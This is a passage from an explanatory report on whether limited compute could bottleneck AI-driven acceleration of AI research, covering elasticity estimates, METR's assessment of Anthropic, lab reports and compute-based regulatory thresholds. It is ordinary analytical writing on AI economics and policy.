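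The first estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make research effort and compute complements rather than substitutes. The evidence from these companies is compatible with almost any elasticity from zero to well above 2.

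### How tight is the bottleneck?

Without a reliable estimate for AI research, both sides have used estimates from other parts of the economy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that with an elasticity that low, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

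Tom Davidson answered this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he called a rough research note. He calculated that Epoch AI's figure would allow AI software to progress at most about six times as fast as it does now, even with an unlimited number of superhuman researchers. The economic estimates he had heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum between about 2 and 100 times the current pace. Davidson thought a maximum below 10 was implausible, because superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. He noted that a washing-machine factory has no comparable way to substitute better thinking for machines.

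He also doubted that the estimates apply to such a large change. In most of the underlying studies, the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if a company's typical researchers were all as good as its best.

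Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. Manufacturers may need decades to do this, but Davidson suggested that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize their research in days or weeks. This is one of the more speculative steps in his argument, because new research methods would also need testing, and the tests would use the same chips.

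Davidson's most important objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with fixed compute could run more experiments at a given level of capability. He also pointed out that the world's capacity for experiments close in size to the largest models had shrunk over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of compute. If only experiments of that size counted, as a skeptic might argue, and they were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he saw no sign that it had.

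This is good evidence against an elasticity close to zero, such as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. It is weaker evidence against a value like 0.7, because the number of researchers and total compute were both increasing and could have partly made up for the missing large experiments.

Davidson concluded that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would not hold back an explosion until its late stages. However, the two ends of his range predict different speeds fairly early. With a thousand times the labor and equal weights, the production function gives 10 times the original pace at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times at an elasticity of 1. Davidson gave only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

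In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Brookings, 2025), Kording and Marinescu expect a bottleneck in the economy as a whole. They divide production into intelligence and physical work. A recipe can make a cook better, but dinner still requires a cook and a kitchen. Once people use their physical equipment as well as possible, more intelligence adds nothing. They call this intelligence saturation. They cite the computer revolution, which added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak, although chips were improving exponentially.

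In Kording and Marinescu's model, effective compute is plentiful and physical inputs are scarce. Applying the model to AI research means treating chips as the scarce equipment and research effort as the intelligence that directs it. Kording and Marinescu do not make that argument, and they mention that patents in computing and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, against the general trend. They also take their elasticity from the same line of manufacturing research as Epoch AI, so their result is not an independent reason to expect a bottleneck in AI research.

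Forecasts of AI progress can depend entirely on how they assume compute affects algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. They assumed that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress too. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only explosion. Their forecast is useful for planning around a chip shortage, but it cannot show whether abundant automated researchers could overcome the shortage.

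A company could test the question more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each team improved an algorithm. It could then check whether improvements found in small training runs still worked in large ones, which would show whether researchers need large experiments. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure the elasticity. The largest tests would be hard to run outside the leading companies because they require as much compute as training a leading model.

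### Falling costs

Those estimates used data up to 2024, and measurements of AI progress have since become much more detailed. The simplest track the price of a fixed level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost per question of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

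The rate at which AI costs fall varies widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study it cites found that the cost of a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another.

Cheaper chips explain little of Epoch AI's 13-fold decline. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of compute falls by about half every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Dividing the decline by 1.4 leaves a factor of about nine for better algorithms and everything else, including lower profit margins.

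A factor of nine a year shows that the same hardware can do far more than it used to, but researchers may have needed more hardware to achieve this. Companies found the cheaper methods while rapidly expanding their compute, and they can train a small, cheap model on the output of a larger one that was expensive to build. The price of using a model doesn't include most of those costs.

### Anthropic's faster progress

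The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes how METR reached this figure. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

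Doubling the pace of overall progress requires more than doubling the pace of research itself. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explained that effective compute grows through both more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the additional growth, so they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The figure is 2.5 if algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the growth, and 3 if they provided half.

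Labor is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumed an elasticity of 1 and equal weights for labor and experiments, so labor has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. For a slightly wider speed-up range of 2 to 3 times, effective labor has to increase 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raised the estimate to perhaps 10 times. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up from internal models at about 12 times.

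A precise figure for the increase in labor would be enough to calculate the elasticity. The table shows how much labor it would take to make algorithms improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast, based on the production function with equal weights and no additional compute for experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor needed for 2.5 times the pace | Labor needed for 3 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |
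| 0.7 | 12 times | 26 times |
| 1 | 6 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 5 times | 6 times |

Cotra's estimate of 10 and the staff's estimate of 12 would fit an elasticity of either 0.7 or 1, because a twofold speed-up is too small to distinguish the two values. In the long run, an elasticity of 0.7 would cap progress at five times its earlier pace, while an elasticity of 1 would impose no cap.

Estimates of the increase in labor are also rough. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cautioned that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. But if the new code was as good and concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions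 and conclusion.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would count against a low elasticity, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

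### The chips were not fixed

The larger difficulty is that Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its findings, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year in November 2026. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. Tadepalli uses a model in which the two inputs multiply:

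software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that share by the 80% that METR attributed to AI gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own contribution was less than half.

AI may still have mattered as much as METR thought. If Anthropic bought the additional compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the result required both AI and compute, just as the weapons of 1948–49 required both better designs and more material. But Tadepalli's point matters when the number of chips is fixed, because without additional compute for experiments, the same AI systems would have sped up Anthropic's research by less.

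The causes of progress are also hard to separate in the wider record. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures of AI capability. Models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers introduced this reasoning at about the same time as they began using more compute to run models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It is therefore unclear from the trend how much each change contributed.

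### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

OpenAI measured its supply of AI labor more directly. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

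These figures show AI replacing human labor, rather than labor replacing compute. They give little information about how many additional experiments the agents' work required. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the rise in the success rate may understate the agents' improvement if the tasks got harder, or overstate it if researchers learned to pick suitable ones.

According to OpenAI's report, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Much of that pays for chips. If a company's supply of chips were fixed, AIs doing research would use computing time that their experiments also need, so adding more AIs could slow the research.

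Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organizational investment.

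One would expect a steady index if compute were the bottleneck and additional code did little to relieve it. But according to the report, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The index could therefore also have stayed steady because human attention was scarce, and it would become less scarce as the agents improved.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more optimistic, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). AI could have contributed a large part of the progress without making it faster than before, if other sources of progress had slowed. The situation may also have changed since the October report. Without new figures, the earlier measurement is the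 stronger evidence.

None of these companies held its compute constant, so their reports don't directly answer the question about fixed chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. If several companies did so, economists could use real numbers instead of Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute.

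### Limits that loosen by themselves

The same uncertainty affects rules that use compute to estimate how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be. Compute is easier to measure than capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumed that a general-purpose model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

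A limit of this kind loosens as algorithms improve, just as a skilled designer can make more bombs from the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. As a made-up example, suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same performance. After two years, a model trained with just under the limit would be as capable as one that had used nine times the limit when the rule was written. If AI then doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the limit would loosen that much in one year. The Act allows regulators to lower the limit, but they would need to know how quickly algorithms are improving inside companies that keep most of their methods secret.

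If a limit counts only training operations, developers can also move compute to running the model, which lets it reason longer over each answer.

Tadepalli's analysis supports restricting the compute that companies use for research. How well this would work depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. If it is well below 1, a cap on research compute would also cap the pace of algorithmic progress, however many AI researchers a company had. If it is above 1, companies could increasingly get around the cap with more AI labor, although they would need chips to run it.

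Other proposals try to measure progress or capability instead. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. Applying the threshold therefore requires separating AI's contribution from that of compute. METR and Tadepalli did this and got different results. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

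At the end of that month, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

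Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity would fall whether predictions improved through more chips or better algorithms, so neither would loosen the limit.

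Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Companies would then have a reason to focus their research on kinds of progress that the limit did not count.
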